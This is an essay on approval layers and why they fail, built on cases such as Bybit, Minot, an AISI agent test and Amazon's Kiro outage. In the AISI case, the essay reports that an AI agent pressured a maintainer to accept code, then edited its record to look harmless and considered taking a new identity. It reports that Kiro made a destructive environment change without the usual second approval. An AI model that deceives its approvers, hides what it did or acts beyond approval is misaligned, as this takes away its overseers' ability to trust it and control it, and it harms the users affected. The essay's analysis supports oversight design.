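This is the closest real case to an AI agent trying to persuade an approver to accept a high-consequence action. One maintainer refused, in a single approval layer, so we can't tell from this case whether a second maintainer would have made the same decision. When people challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A company whose treasurer refuses a payment should therefore make sure the next approver can see both her refusal and the original request.

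AISI did not treat the outcome as reassuring. It said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. It also gave reasons not to overstate the danger. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, adds that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

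AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now introducing tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These changes should make AISI's tests safer for everyone else, but they do not protect a maintainer from malicious code sent by another source.

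### The second approval that Amazon's agent did not need

Approvers can refuse an action only if they are asked to approve it. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent at Amazon, had caused an outage in December after making a change without the usual second approval. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources, whom TechTarget quotes. The outage lasted 13 hours, The Decoder reported.

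Two people normally have to approve Kiro's proposed changes, according to Gizmodo. In this case, Kiro was reportedly working for an engineer with unusually broad permissions, and Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of that engineer. It could therefore make the change without anyone else's approval.

Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Financial Times' sources described a second outage, but The Stack reported that Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

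Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Neither account comes from an independent inquiry. The two sides disagree about whether the AI was at fault but largely agree about the permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer's access was broader than expected, and later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That suggests nobody else had to approve the December change. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

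An approval rule can fail in this way without any approver making a mistake. If the company in the payment example let its agent use the finance director's login, and her account could release payments alone, the agent could make a payment without the three approvals required by the written policy. The agent's intelligence and intent hardly matter here. Someone has to test whether the software blocks a payment that has only two approvals.

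In March, a second dispute arose over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied on 11 March, according to the sceptical commentary *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, according to Fortune (2026), an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This denial need not contradict its earlier statement about peer review, because that statement concerned AWS, which Amazon said was not involved in the shopping-site incidents.

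The outdated wiki could have misled a second approver as easily as it misled the agent. An engineer who checked the advice against the same page would have found that it matched.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

One well-documented case, such as Bybit's, is enough to show that several approvers can all be wrong. The maintainer's case likewise shows that one refusal can stop an action. But neither can be used to estimate how often approvals fail.

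Someone who only reads the news can't tell how often approvals fail if refusals go unreported. Suppose organisations receive 10,000 bad requests in a year and one in 1,000 gets every approval it needs. The news then reports ten disasters and none of the 9,990 refusals. If organisations instead receive only 20 bad requests and half get through, the news still reports ten disasters, although approvals are 500 times more likely to fail.

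A company also can't estimate a beta factor (the share of errors that come from a shared cause) from such cases. It would need to count the errors that one approver made and another caught as well, and most organisations don't record those. At Minot, for example, an earlier crew may once have missed a warhead that the next crew found, and people outside the base might not have heard about it.

The cases are also an odd sample, because the facts came out in such different ways.

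| Case | How the facts came out |
|---|---|
| Minot | A crew at the destination found the warheads |
| Mayfield | Spanish police matched the fingerprint to another man |
| Bybit | More than $1.5 billion disappeared |
| Hong Kong | The employee contacted headquarters |
| B-59 | A former crew member talked to a journalist three decades later |
| The open-source project | AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic |

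Failures are more likely than refusals to become known, because a large theft is hard to hide and a refusal usually leaves nothing to investigate. If AISI had not been monitoring its own network, the maintainer would probably have rejected one more suspicious piece of code and never learned that an AI agent had written it. The four failures and two refusals described here therefore don't mean that approvers fail twice as often as they succeed.

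Hindsight also makes a shared cause look more decisive than it may have been. Bybit's single display was obviously dangerous after the theft, but other organisations have presumably used a single display for years without losing money. This does not prove the arrangement is safe, since they may never have received a bad request that exploited it. A company can learn more from its own approvals if it records every refusal and every error a later approver caught.
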